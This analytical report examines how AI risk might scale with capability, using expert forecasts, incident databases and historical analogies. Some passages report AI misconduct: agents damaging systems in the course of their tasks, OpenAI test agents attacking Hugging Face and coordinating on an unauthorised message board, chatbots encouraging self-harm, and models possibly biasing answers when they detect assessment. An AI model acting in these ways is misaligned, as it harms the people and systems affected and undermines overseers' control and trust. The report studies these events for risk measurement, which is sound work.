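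*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, reaches a similar multiple using historical cases, expert judgment and comparable events. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. These increases imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate of added deaths depends as much on the assumed size of an epidemic as on the effect of AI. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates.

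### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates, from May and June 2026, that cover more than biology. The estimates depend on how far AI has advanced by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means AI causes more than 10 percent of all people to die within five years.

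| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The same two scenarios give different ratios for different periods. One likely reason is that AI in the slow world may catch up after 2030, narrowing the gap in capability. The forecasters also thought that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Their estimates therefore mix the effects of capability level and speed.

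The table does allow one comparison that doesn't depend on the size of the capability gap between the two worlds. If catastrophe risk by 2030 and cybercrime losses in 2031 were both power laws in capability, the exponent for catastrophe would be about six times the exponent for cybercrime (ln 12.5/ln 1.52). Part of the difference arises because most of the cybercrime would happen anyway. Even so, the experts clearly don't expect all harms to follow the same curve.

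In September, the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish forecasts that depend on a numerical measure of capability. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, then estimate it again assuming that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 is at the 75th percentile of their forecasts. This assumption raised the estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42. If the higher score were a hypothetical 5 points above the level behind the first estimate, the difference would correspond to roughly one doubling of time horizon, at the rate that held when the index launched. Estimated risk would then grow as about the 0.5 power of time horizon.

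A high score in March 2027 would also suggest faster progress up to 2030, so the factor of 1.42 reflects more than the effect of those few points. The forecasts come from AI models, whose median probability for a catastrophe by 2050 was 6 percent, compared with 2 percent for the human experts. Individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. But researchers could easily repeat the method at many scores, which would produce a curve of forecasts instead of two points.

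### Severity ratings without a capability level

Surveys that don't state a level of capability are even less informative about the curve. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 kinds if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, they still put it above 10 percent for five kinds.

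The survey thus compares two levels of precaution but no levels of capability, and each expert had to imagine how capable AI would become. Suppose two experts both believe that risk is 1 percent today and grows as the square of capability. One expects capability to double in five years and answers 4 percent, while the other expects it to quadruple and answers 16 percent. A third expert, who thinks risk is proportional to capability and expects a 16-fold gain, also answers 16 percent. The ratings therefore can't separate beliefs about how risk grows with capability from beliefs about how fast capability will grow.

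Average severity can't be used to measure expected harm, because the experts rated severity on a scale from 1 to 5 whose steps are very uneven. "Substantial" harm includes 1 to 99 casualties, the next level runs up to a million deaths, and the top level has no upper limit. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition.

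The figures are also hard to reconcile with those from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely within five years. The institute's median expert gave only a 62 percent chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The two surveys may not contradict each other, because the 18 risks overlap heavily and the Delphi study also covers harms such as the collapse of democracy. But the wording and the choice of categories clearly affect the answers. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against the real world.

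### Can anyone check the estimates?

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. Participants at the 2026 risk-modelling workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. The catastrophes have not happened, few near misses have been documented, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Even if researchers waited for data, they would need about 190 years without an epidemic to favour a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent by odds of ten to one, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

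Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data, but the records are poor. Attackers also use AI in ways that investigators can't see, which makes it increasingly hard to say what they could do without it. A model that covers only some kinds of attack gives at best a lower bound on total risk. And defenders change their methods from month to month, so a model of one attack against a fixed defence soon goes out of date.

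Another problem is that the factors in a model are correlated. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.6 if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 58 if they all go the same way. SaferAI draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves some of this correlation. To describe it fully, researchers would have to estimate a relationship for every pair of factors, which means 45 estimates for ten factors.

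AI models that simulate experts could make these estimates cheaper to collect. Their estimates can be consistent with one another and with human answers, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for AI risk, and the human experts they imitate disagree. The workshop report also warns that the models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. As models become more capable, they may get better at detecting when they are being assessed, and their answers could become biased.

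The participants did not settle on a standard of proof, but they suggested some partial checks. Researchers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, and therefore where better data would help. They can build several models with different assumptions and see whether the same safeguard works best in each, even if the estimates of total risk differ. They can also test one link at a time, for example by comparing the uplift assumed in a model with the uplift measured in a trial.

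The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares people's predictions with the results of a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory. The same people also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and their estimates varied widely. Someone who predicted the trial's results correctly probably understands how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory. But a forecast of outbreaks also depends on how many people would try to cause one, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

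## Records of real incidents

Unlike forecasts, incident databases record harm that has already happened. Their totals have climbed quickly in the same years that AI became much more capable. A plot of one against the other is hard to interpret, though, because the totals also rise when more people use AI and when journalists report more of what goes wrong.

### How the databases collect events

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Human editors decide what goes into it, working mostly from news stories, legal allegations and other public statements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Because near harm counts, the database includes an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

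Entries differ enormously in size. A single car crash can be an entry, and so can the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to many families being falsely accused of fraud and the government eventually resigned. Editors have to decide whether a disinformation campaign that runs for years is one incident or hundreds. They often can't find out how many people an event harmed, or whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

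Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from this database and a similar one. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harm that builds up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking. Where a report didn't establish whether any harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

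The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages. It has broader coverage than the AI Incident Database and also logs hazards, meaning potential dangers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the monitor's monthly peak as 435 incidents, in January 2026. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025.

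A third project, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), grades the entries in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a version from June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has severity ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident.

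### The yearly counts

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) quotes a count of 149 for 2023 from the 2025 AI Index, and the 2026 AI Index gives 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The count therefore grew by 56 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025, or 2.4-fold over the two years. Editors keep revising the counts for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so these figures may change.

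*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the 1,200 incidents that the database held in mid-October 2025. The MIT version from June 2026 had 1,498. The difference suggests a rough figure for 2026 of about 38 new entries a month, compared with an average of 30 incidents a month in 2025. Some of the new entries probably concern older events, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

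### Power laws from shared growth

Suppose the number of incidents grows exponentially over time, as N = N₀e^(ht), and capability does too, as C = C₀e^(gt). Solving the second equation for t and substituting the result into the first gives

N = N₀ · (C/C₀)^(h/g)

This is an exact power law, although the derivation does not require capability to cause incidents. The exponent h/g is the ratio of the two growth rates.

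At the rate of the last two years, the incident count doubles about every 18.7 months. If capability, measured by time horizon, doubled every seven months, the exponent would be 7/18.7, or 0.37. If it doubled every four months, close to the recent rate AISI calculated for software tasks, the exponent would be 0.21. On logarithmic axes, the three yearly counts would lie almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² above 0.999.

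The balance of a savings account that pays 5 percent interest a year would fit the incident counts just as well, with incidents growing as roughly the ninth power of the balance.

The exponent also depends on which record of incidents is used. Williams and Scurrell cite the security company CrowdStrike, which observed that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 percent in one year. If capability doubles every seven months, that rise gives an exponent of about 0.54 instead of 0.37.

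More years of data won't solve the problem if both trends continue, but a period in which progress stalled while use kept growing would help.

### Use and reporting

The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of AI use, times the rate of harm per use, times the share of harms that the database records. A curve of risk against capability at fixed exposure describes only the rate of harm per use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either doesn't exist or isn't public, so nobody can simply divide incidents by users.

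The table shows what the 2.4-fold rise would mean under different assumptions about use and reporting. The figures in the first two columns are invented, and the exponents are based on the assumption that capability doubled every seven months.

| Growth in use, 2023 to 2025 | Share of harms recorded | Harm per use | Exponent for harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Unchanged | × 1.2 | 0.08 |
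| 5-fold | Unchanged | × 0.49 | −0.30 |
| 10-fold | Unchanged | × 0.24 | −0.60 |
| 2-fold | Doubles | × 0.61 | −0.21 |
| 5-fold | Falls to a fifth | × 2.4 | 0.37 |

If the share of incidents that get recorded stayed the same, incidents per user fell if the number of users grew more than 2.4-fold and rose if it grew less. More interest from journalists would raise that share, but it could also have fallen, because editors review each case by hand and may not keep up if harms multiply. The three counts are therefore compatible with AI becoming either safer or considerably more dangerous per use.

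Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. Analysts first define a precise question, including who is at risk and what counts as harm. They then estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods, using direct records if there are any, and otherwise partial sources or expert judgment. If the plausible values span more than a factor of a hundred, they give no answer. They label the trend "escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. Two other labels cover cases where exposure is not growing.

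A "mitigating" trend can still mean more harm in total, and the label can be uncertain. Suppose estimated harm doubles while estimated use triples. If each of the four estimates (harm and use in each period) has a 95 percent interval from half to twice its value, there is still about a 28 percent chance that harm per use actually rose.

Their main example is how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when people in the United States seek support. An AI search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When the search also estimated how many cases each entry covered, the 2024 figure stayed at 2, but the 2025 figure rose to between 10,014 and 110,025. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concern individual people, three report safety tests, and three are composites. The composites must account for nearly all of the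 2025 total, and one of them is drawn from a statement by OpenAI about the number of affected users.

The harm thus grew sixfold if one counts entries, or more than 5,000-fold if one counts cases. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly treat database figures as lower bounds, but comparing two lower bounds can mislead. The bound for 2024 may be so low only because nobody had published a comparable total for that year.

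New laws may not supply the missing data. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but it does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only very severe events at a handful of leading developers, and it does not require public disclosure either.

### Driverless cars

Exposure is much easier to measure for driverless cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Cars are also a useful test because a more capable car should crash less often per mile, which would give a negative exponent.

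Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, from July 2014 to February 2025, that they classed as involving autonomous vehicles. They could compare incidents with California's mileage for the four years to November 2024, and counted 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The fitted rate fell by 0.023 each month, or from about 2.2 to 1.1 over the four years. With so few incidents, a fall of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

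That rate divides incidents from inside and outside California by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded faster in other states than in California, the true rate fell more steeply than estimated. Abraham and colleagues mention that human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but warn against a direct comparison. The database includes near misses and software faults that nobody would report to the police, and omits many minor collisions that no journalist covered.

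Over the decade, the use of driverless cars grew roughly a hundredfold, yet the database never recorded more than four incidents involving them in a month. Either the cars became much safer per mile, or the press stopped covering their smaller accidents. California's official collision reports could help settle this, since the state also collects the cars' mileage.

News reports are a poor substitute for those official records. From 2019 on, California registered up to 22 collisions a month, and the correlation between its monthly figures and the database's was only 0.12. In October 2023, the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to nearly zero, but the risk score that Abraham and colleagues calculated from the database rose because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

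Abraham and colleagues hoped to correct for such distortions with methods from public health. During an epidemic, health agencies rarely know the true number of infections, so they judge whether an outbreak is growing, stable or declining and act on that. The researchers' model adjusts incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where the data allow, then assigns each month to one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents to incidents that are rare and under control. For cars, they compared these phases with phases based on official collision data. The two matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. They concluded that experts have to judge the phase, using the model as one of several aids.

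Severity is even harder to measure. Abraham and colleagues weighted each incident 1 if negligible, 3 if minor, 10 if substantial and 50 if severe. Of the 75 incidents, 72 (96 percent) were negligible or minor, three were substantial and none was severe. The weighted total rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078). A straight line fitted to the unweighted counts showed no clear trend, but a regression designed for count data found a rise (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious.

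The ratings are too odd to support much of a conclusion. They come from a field meant to capture the impact on national security. Of the three incidents rated "substantial", one involved a navigation app during a wildfire and another consisted of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software; neither was a crash. Two well-known fatal crashes, of a Tesla in May 2016 and an Uber test car in March 2018, received lower ratings. If both were weighted as severe incidents, the slope would change, on a rough calculation, from +0.011 to about −0.005 a month, so whether severity appears to rise or fall depends on how these two early crashes are rated.

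### An apparent threshold in deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues also applied their model to 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Nobody records how many people make deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They used Google searches for the word "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

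After these corrections, risk stayed low for five years, stepped up in March 2022 and remained at the higher level for the next 43 months. The paper links the step to the arrival of more realistic tools. Taken at face value, this step is the closest thing to a threshold in the incident records.

However, the algorithm that found the step fits every series as flat stretches separated by jumps, so it would also divide a smooth rise into steps. The estimate of exposure is weak too, because a developer who marks a program as a favourite may never use it, and criminals may use it without marking it. Unlike for cars, there is also no official record of deepfakes to check the result against.

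### A power-law tail in news coverage

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger catalogue, built with little human involvement. Software searched hundreds of millions of news items, mostly in English and Chinese, and found 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. It then grouped the reports by event, leaving 54,386 incidents.

The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail. About 30 percent of incidents have only one report and the average is 4.9, but 3.5 percent have more than 20. Zhang and colleagues found that the tail approximately follows a power law with an exponent of about 2.53.

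This exponent, 2.53, describes how publicity varies between incidents. It doesn't measure how severe the incidents were or how risk changes with capability, so it would be wrong to use it in a formula for expected deaths or losses. The car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied averaged 7.5 reports each, twice as many as the deepfake incidents, although nearly all the car incidents were negligible or minor.

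The method may also have cut off the tail of the distribution. No incident has more than 151 reports. With a power law from 20 reports upwards, about 11 incidents should exceed that number if the exponent describes the chance of exceeding a given size, or about 86 if it describes the density. The software looked for reports of the same event using two searches, each of which returned only the 150 most similar reports. One report plus 150 matches makes 151, so the maximum is unlikely to be a coincidence.

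### What severity grades can support

In the MIT tracker, most incidents have low grades. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a grade of 1 and only 10 have a grade of 5. Like SaferAI's ranking of tasks, the grades put incidents in order but don't measure how far apart they are.

Total and average severity depend on the number assigned to each grade, even when those numbers keep the grades in the same order. Suppose one year has ten incidents of grade 2, and the next has five of grade 1 and two of grade 5. If each incident's severity equals its grade, total severity falls from 20 to 15. If grade 1 counts as 1 and each higher grade is ten times as bad as the one below it, total severity rises from 100 to 20,005.

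Claims that depend only on the order of the grades are safer. A researcher could check whether the share of incidents graded 4 or 5 has risen, or whether one kind of harm tends to get higher grades than another. Giudici and colleagues make the second comparison and find that, for direct harm, malicious content tends most strongly towards high grades and environmental harm least strongly.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate an index of how unevenly the incidents are spread across the grades. Environmental harm ranks first on this index, apparently because nearly all incidents have the lowest positive grade for it. They warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, and a reader who misses the warning would get the order of severity nearly backwards.

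A rising share of high severity grades could mean that AI was doing more serious harm, or that editors with too many reports had begun to skip the minor ones.

### Incidents caused by AI agents

The records of incidents involving AI agents are newer and cover a narrower range of systems. To find incidents they could rebuild for their experiments, Wang and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 199 that met their criteria. Of these, 63 date from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. The monthly rate rose 2.6-fold, from about 5 to nearly 14.

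Nearly all the growth came from incidents without an attacker, in which an agent did damage while trying to do its job. These rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in ten months of 2026, a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, a 1.4-fold increase in the monthly rate.

This shift is more informative than the total. If people had only started to report all agent failures more often, both groups should have grown at similar rates. The shift also fits Greenblatt's expectation that people will give more capable systems more work and wider permissions, since an agent can delete a company's database only if it has access.

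But the two groups entered the catalogue in different ways. In 89 of the 199 cases, researchers demonstrated an attack on a commercial product, and all but one of these involved an attacker. The number of these cases depends on how many demonstrations researchers choose to publish. Only 72 cases caused real-world harm, and 62 of those had no attacker. Wang and colleagues also collected the reports through web searches, which may turn up recent events more easily than older ones.

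The underlying reports contain many mistakes. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 they first collected, usually because a number, a date or the name of a model was wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The catalogue also does not record how many tasks people gave to agents. If that number grew more than 2.6-fold between the two periods, reported incidents per task fell.

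### How one event can dominate

When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people at first believed only one or two were involved. METR then sent two of its staff, along with Greenblatt, to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26. OpenAI redacted some of it, but METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

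According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), investigators counted about 700 attackers over six days. They also found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Wang and colleagues add that no human attacker directed the agents.

The attack is one of 136 agent incidents in 2026. Weighting each incident by the number of agents that took part, and assuming each of the other 135 involved one agent, gives a total of 835, of which the attack makes up 84 percent. Before METR's investigation, the same calculation would have given a total of 136 or 137.

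A single event and the decision about how to weight it change the estimated exponent just as much. Suppose again that capability doubles every seven months. It would then have grown about threefold from the middle of 2025 to the middle of the ten-month period in 2026. On that assumption, the simple count of agent incidents gives an exponent of about 0.9, slightly less than linear, and the weighted count gives about 2.5, steeper than a square law.

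The number of agents is a crude measure of severity, since 700 agents may not do 700 times as much damage as one. Weighting incidents by money lost or people affected would be better, but one very large event could dominate those totals too. Leaving the attack out as an outlier would give a steadier trend, but it would also remove the most important observation in the series if most of the risk from AI comes from rare and very large events.

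## Evidence from road speed, weapons and industrial accidents

Some older technologies have much longer and better records of harm than AI. For a few of them, researchers have measured how harm changes with a technical quantity such as speed or explosive power. The best-documented power law of this kind links traffic speed to the number of crashes.

### Traffic speed and crashes

When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, it also began a series of trials with different speed limits. Göran Nilsson, who worked on most of them, drew a general rule from the results. As Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, explains it, a change in average speed from v₀ to v₁ changes the number of crashes from N₀ to N₁, where

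N₁/N₀ = (v₁/v₀)^E

The exponent E is 2 for all crashes that injure someone, 3 for those that kill or seriously injure someone, and 4 for fatal crashes. If average speed rises by 10 percent, injury crashes rise by 21 percent, serious ones by 33 percent and fatal ones by 46 percent.

Nilsson started from kinetic energy, which grows as the square of speed. Braking distance does too, so a car that needs 100 metres to brake from 100 km/h needs 81 metres from 90 km/h. Nilsson assumed that the number of injury crashes and the chance that an injury crash kills someone both grow as the square of speed. The number of fatal crashes is the product of the two, so it grows as the fourth power of speed. For serious crashes, Nilsson chose an exponent of 3 without a separate derivation, because serious injuries are rarer than slight ones and more common than deaths.

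Physics makes these exponents plausible, but only crash records can confirm them. Governments often change a speed limit without changing the road, which is close to an experiment. In 1979, Sweden cut the limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h to save energy, and average speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h. Fatal crashes fell by 52 percent, more than the 36 percent the model predicts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the observed fall is 10 to 90 percent, which allows any exponent from about 1 to 21.

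One trial is therefore weak evidence, but *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) draws on 526 estimates from 115 studies. The table gives the best estimates of the exponent, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of crash | Rural roads and motorways | Urban roads |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 4.1 (2.9 to 5.3) | 2.6 (0.3 to 4.9) |
| Serious injury | 2.6 (−2.7 to 7.9) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) |
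| Slight injury | 1.1 (0.0 to 2.2) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| Damage to property only | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |

On these figures, a 10 percent rise in speed brings 48 percent more fatal crashes on rural roads and motorways but 28 percent more on urban roads. The two intervals for fatal crashes overlap, so that difference could be due to chance. However, *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010) reports a significantly lower exponent for serious casualties on main urban roads than on rural highways, and a lower one on rural highways than on freeways. It also finds only weak evidence that the exponent rises steadily with severity.

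If the exponent does rise with severity, the result depends heavily on which outcomes are counted. Most crashes are minor, so a plot of all crashes against speed would make harm appear to grow roughly in proportion to speed and would hide the much steeper rise in deaths.

### Power law or exponential?

Under a power law, cutting speed from 100 to 75 km/h reduces fatal crashes by the same percentage as cutting it from 20 to 15 km/h. Elvik finds this implausible because few crashes at 20 km/h are fatal. But the rarity of fatal crashes at low speed doesn't by itself refute a fourth-power law, under which they are 625 times rarer at 20 km/h than at 100.

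The data are a better reason to doubt the power law, which should have the same exponent at every initial speed. Elvik grouped the estimates for injury crashes by the speed of traffic before the change. Among groups with more than one estimate, the average exponent was above 3 in every group over 80 km/h, between 1.1 and 1.4 from 60 to 80 km/h, and about 2 from 40 to 60 km/h.

Elvik then joined the groups into one curve from 115 km/h down to 25 km/h and fitted both a power law and an exponential to it. For fatal crashes, both fits had an R² of at least 0.98, and which was higher depended on whether precise estimates got more weight. For injury crashes, the exponential fitted slightly better. Elvik concluded that the evidence on the whole favours the exponential.

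The high R² values are less impressive than they look because Elvik calculated each point on the curve by multiplying the previous one by a new ratio, which was bound to produce a fairly smooth slope. Elvik accepts that grouping the data probably raised R², although groups half as wide gave similar results for injury crashes.

For fatal crashes, the power curve has an exponent of about 4.2, and the exponential curve has a growth rate of 0.069 per km/h. If both are set to 1 at 80 km/h, they are close together at lower speeds but diverge quickly at higher speeds.

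| Speed | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 60 km/h | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 80 km/h | 1 | 1 |
| 100 km/h | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 160 km/h | 18 | 250 |

The invented line, power law and exponential compared earlier diverged in the same way. The road-speed data are real and the mechanism is well understood, but a forecast for a speed only 40 percent above the range of the data still depends mostly on the choice of curve.

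Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, repeated the comparison with studies that used data from after 2000. The power law and the exponential again both fitted very well. For deaths, the exponential had the higher R² across all speeds, but the power law did when they left out speeds above 95 km/h. Their best estimates of the power-law exponent were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes, both higher than in earlier reviews.

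Cars had become much safer in the meantime. In Norway, the share of driving done in cars with electronic stability control rose from 1 percent in 1996 to 86 percent in 2018. Elvik and colleagues suggest that such systems could make speed matter more. An older car may crash at both 50 and 55 km/h, while one with better brakes stops in time from 50 but not from 55. The better car crashes less often, but whether it crashes depends more on its speed.

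This explanation is only a suggestion. The new review had 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes, while the earlier ones had several hundred in all. It also left out studies of speed humps and other road changes, which the earlier reviews had included, so part of the increase in the exponent may come from the choice of studies.

### Bomb yield and the area destroyed

The area destroyed by a bomb's blast follows a power law in the bomb's yield, the energy it releases, with an exponent below 1. According to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows as the cube root of yield. The area within that distance therefore grows as yield to the power 2/3. Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* explains that the energy spreads through a volume, which grows as the cube of distance, while the destroyed area grows only as the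 square.

Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) assumes that a one-megaton bomb destroys about 20 square miles. An eight-megaton bomb would then destroy about 80 square miles, while eight one-megaton bombs, spaced far enough apart, would destroy about 160. The area destroyed grows in proportion to the number of bombs but less than in proportion to the yield of each, so no single exponent relates destruction to total yield. The relationship depends on how a country divides its explosive power among warheads.

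Bomb yields vary far more than road speeds. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* puts the Hiroshima bomb at 13 kilotons and the largest Soviet test at 58 megatons, about 4,500 times as much. The rule implies a 270-fold increase in area over that range. Safety measures don't affect the exponent, because it comes from geometry.

The number of people harmed depends on where they live as well as on the area destroyed. Suppose a bomb falls on the centre of a city where the number of residents per square mile is inversely proportional to the distance from the centre. The number of people within a given distance then grows in proportion to that distance, so the exponent for people is 1/3, half the exponent for area. If the bomb falls in a desert, it may kill nobody, whatever its yield. Fire further complicates the relationship between yield and harm, because heat can injure people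 farther away than the blast does, as *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects* notes.

Risk also includes the chance that somebody uses the bomb, which depends on governments rather than yield. Doubling the yield could even lower the risk if it deterred an attack. This power law is the most secure one discussed here, but it covers only one physical step between a weapon and the harm it does.

### Smeed's law

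The British statistician Reuben Smeed compared road deaths in 20 countries in 1938. The resulting formula, which appeared in Smeed (1949), *Some statistical aspects of road safety research*, became known as Smeed's law:

D = k · N^(1/3) · P^(2/3)

where D is road deaths per year, N is the number of motor vehicles, P is population and k is a constant. If a country doubles its vehicles and its population stays the same, deaths rise by 26 percent, and deaths per vehicle fall by 37 percent.

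Vehicle numbers measure how widely people use a technology, so this law describes exposure. It also compares different countries, and those with many cars tended to be richer, with better roads and more experienced drivers. The exponent of 1/3 therefore combines the danger of extra traffic with the benefits that tend to come with it.

Smeed's law held for decades and then failed. In *Road traffic intensity of GDP and the explanation of national peaks*, Gaudry and Fridstrøm (2023) fitted the same formula to two sets of data. For 1938 to 1946, the exponent on vehicles was 0.41, not far from Smeed's value. For 1965 to 1998 it was −0.06, so a doubling of vehicles went with about 4 percent fewer deaths. The second fit still had an R² of 0.88, because countries with more people have more road deaths whatever the number of vehicles. As with the economic output of cities, the high R² hid the failure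 of the relationship people cared about, in this case the one between vehicles and deaths.

Road deaths peaked in 18 rich countries between 1970 and 1974 and then fell, although people kept buying cars. Koren and Borsos, in *From Increasing to Decreasing Fatality Figures*, found that deaths per person in European countries typically peaked at about 200 cars per 1,000 people. All of Smeed's 1930s data came from countries with fewer than 230 vehicles per 1,000 people, so he fitted his law almost entirely to the rising part of the curve.

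Koren and Borsos propose a formula that rises and then falls:

D/P = a · (N/P) · e^(−b·N/P)

where a and b are constants. The first part represents growing traffic, and the exponential represents the improvements in cars, roads, law enforcement and attitudes that usually come with it. The peak is at N/P = 1/b, so a peak at 0.2 vehicles per person means that b is 5. The local exponent is then 0.5 at 0.1 vehicles per person, 0 at the peak and −1 at 0.4. If vehicle ownership rises from 0.2 to 0.6 per person, Smeed's law predicts 44 percent more deaths per person, while this curve predicts 59 percent fewer.

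Road deaths per person can peak at different levels of car ownership. In the United States, they peaked at 0.59 vehicles per person. Countries that joined the European Union after 2004 reached 0.2 cars per person 15 to 25 years later than the older members, but were only 5 to 10 years behind them in safety, probably because they could copy what others had learned. Gaudry and Fridstrøm also think part of the fall in deaths came from rich countries moving industries that rely heavily on road transport abroad.

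The law came with no explanation of its mechanism that people could have used to predict the change. In a talk at a university in Montreal in the 1970s, Smeed said he did not know why the relationship held. Others still drew strong conclusions from it. *Smeed's law, seat belts and the emperor's new clothes* argued that safer vehicles deserved no credit for the fall in deaths per vehicle, because the law fitted both single countries over time and many countries at one date. That argument depends on the law continuing to hold.

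### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has no comparable curve, since nobody has plotted accidents against a measure of what reactors can do. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) analysed the industry's long record of accidents by cost. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer per reactor from the 1970s onwards, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl in 1986. The rate has since been roughly stable at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide.

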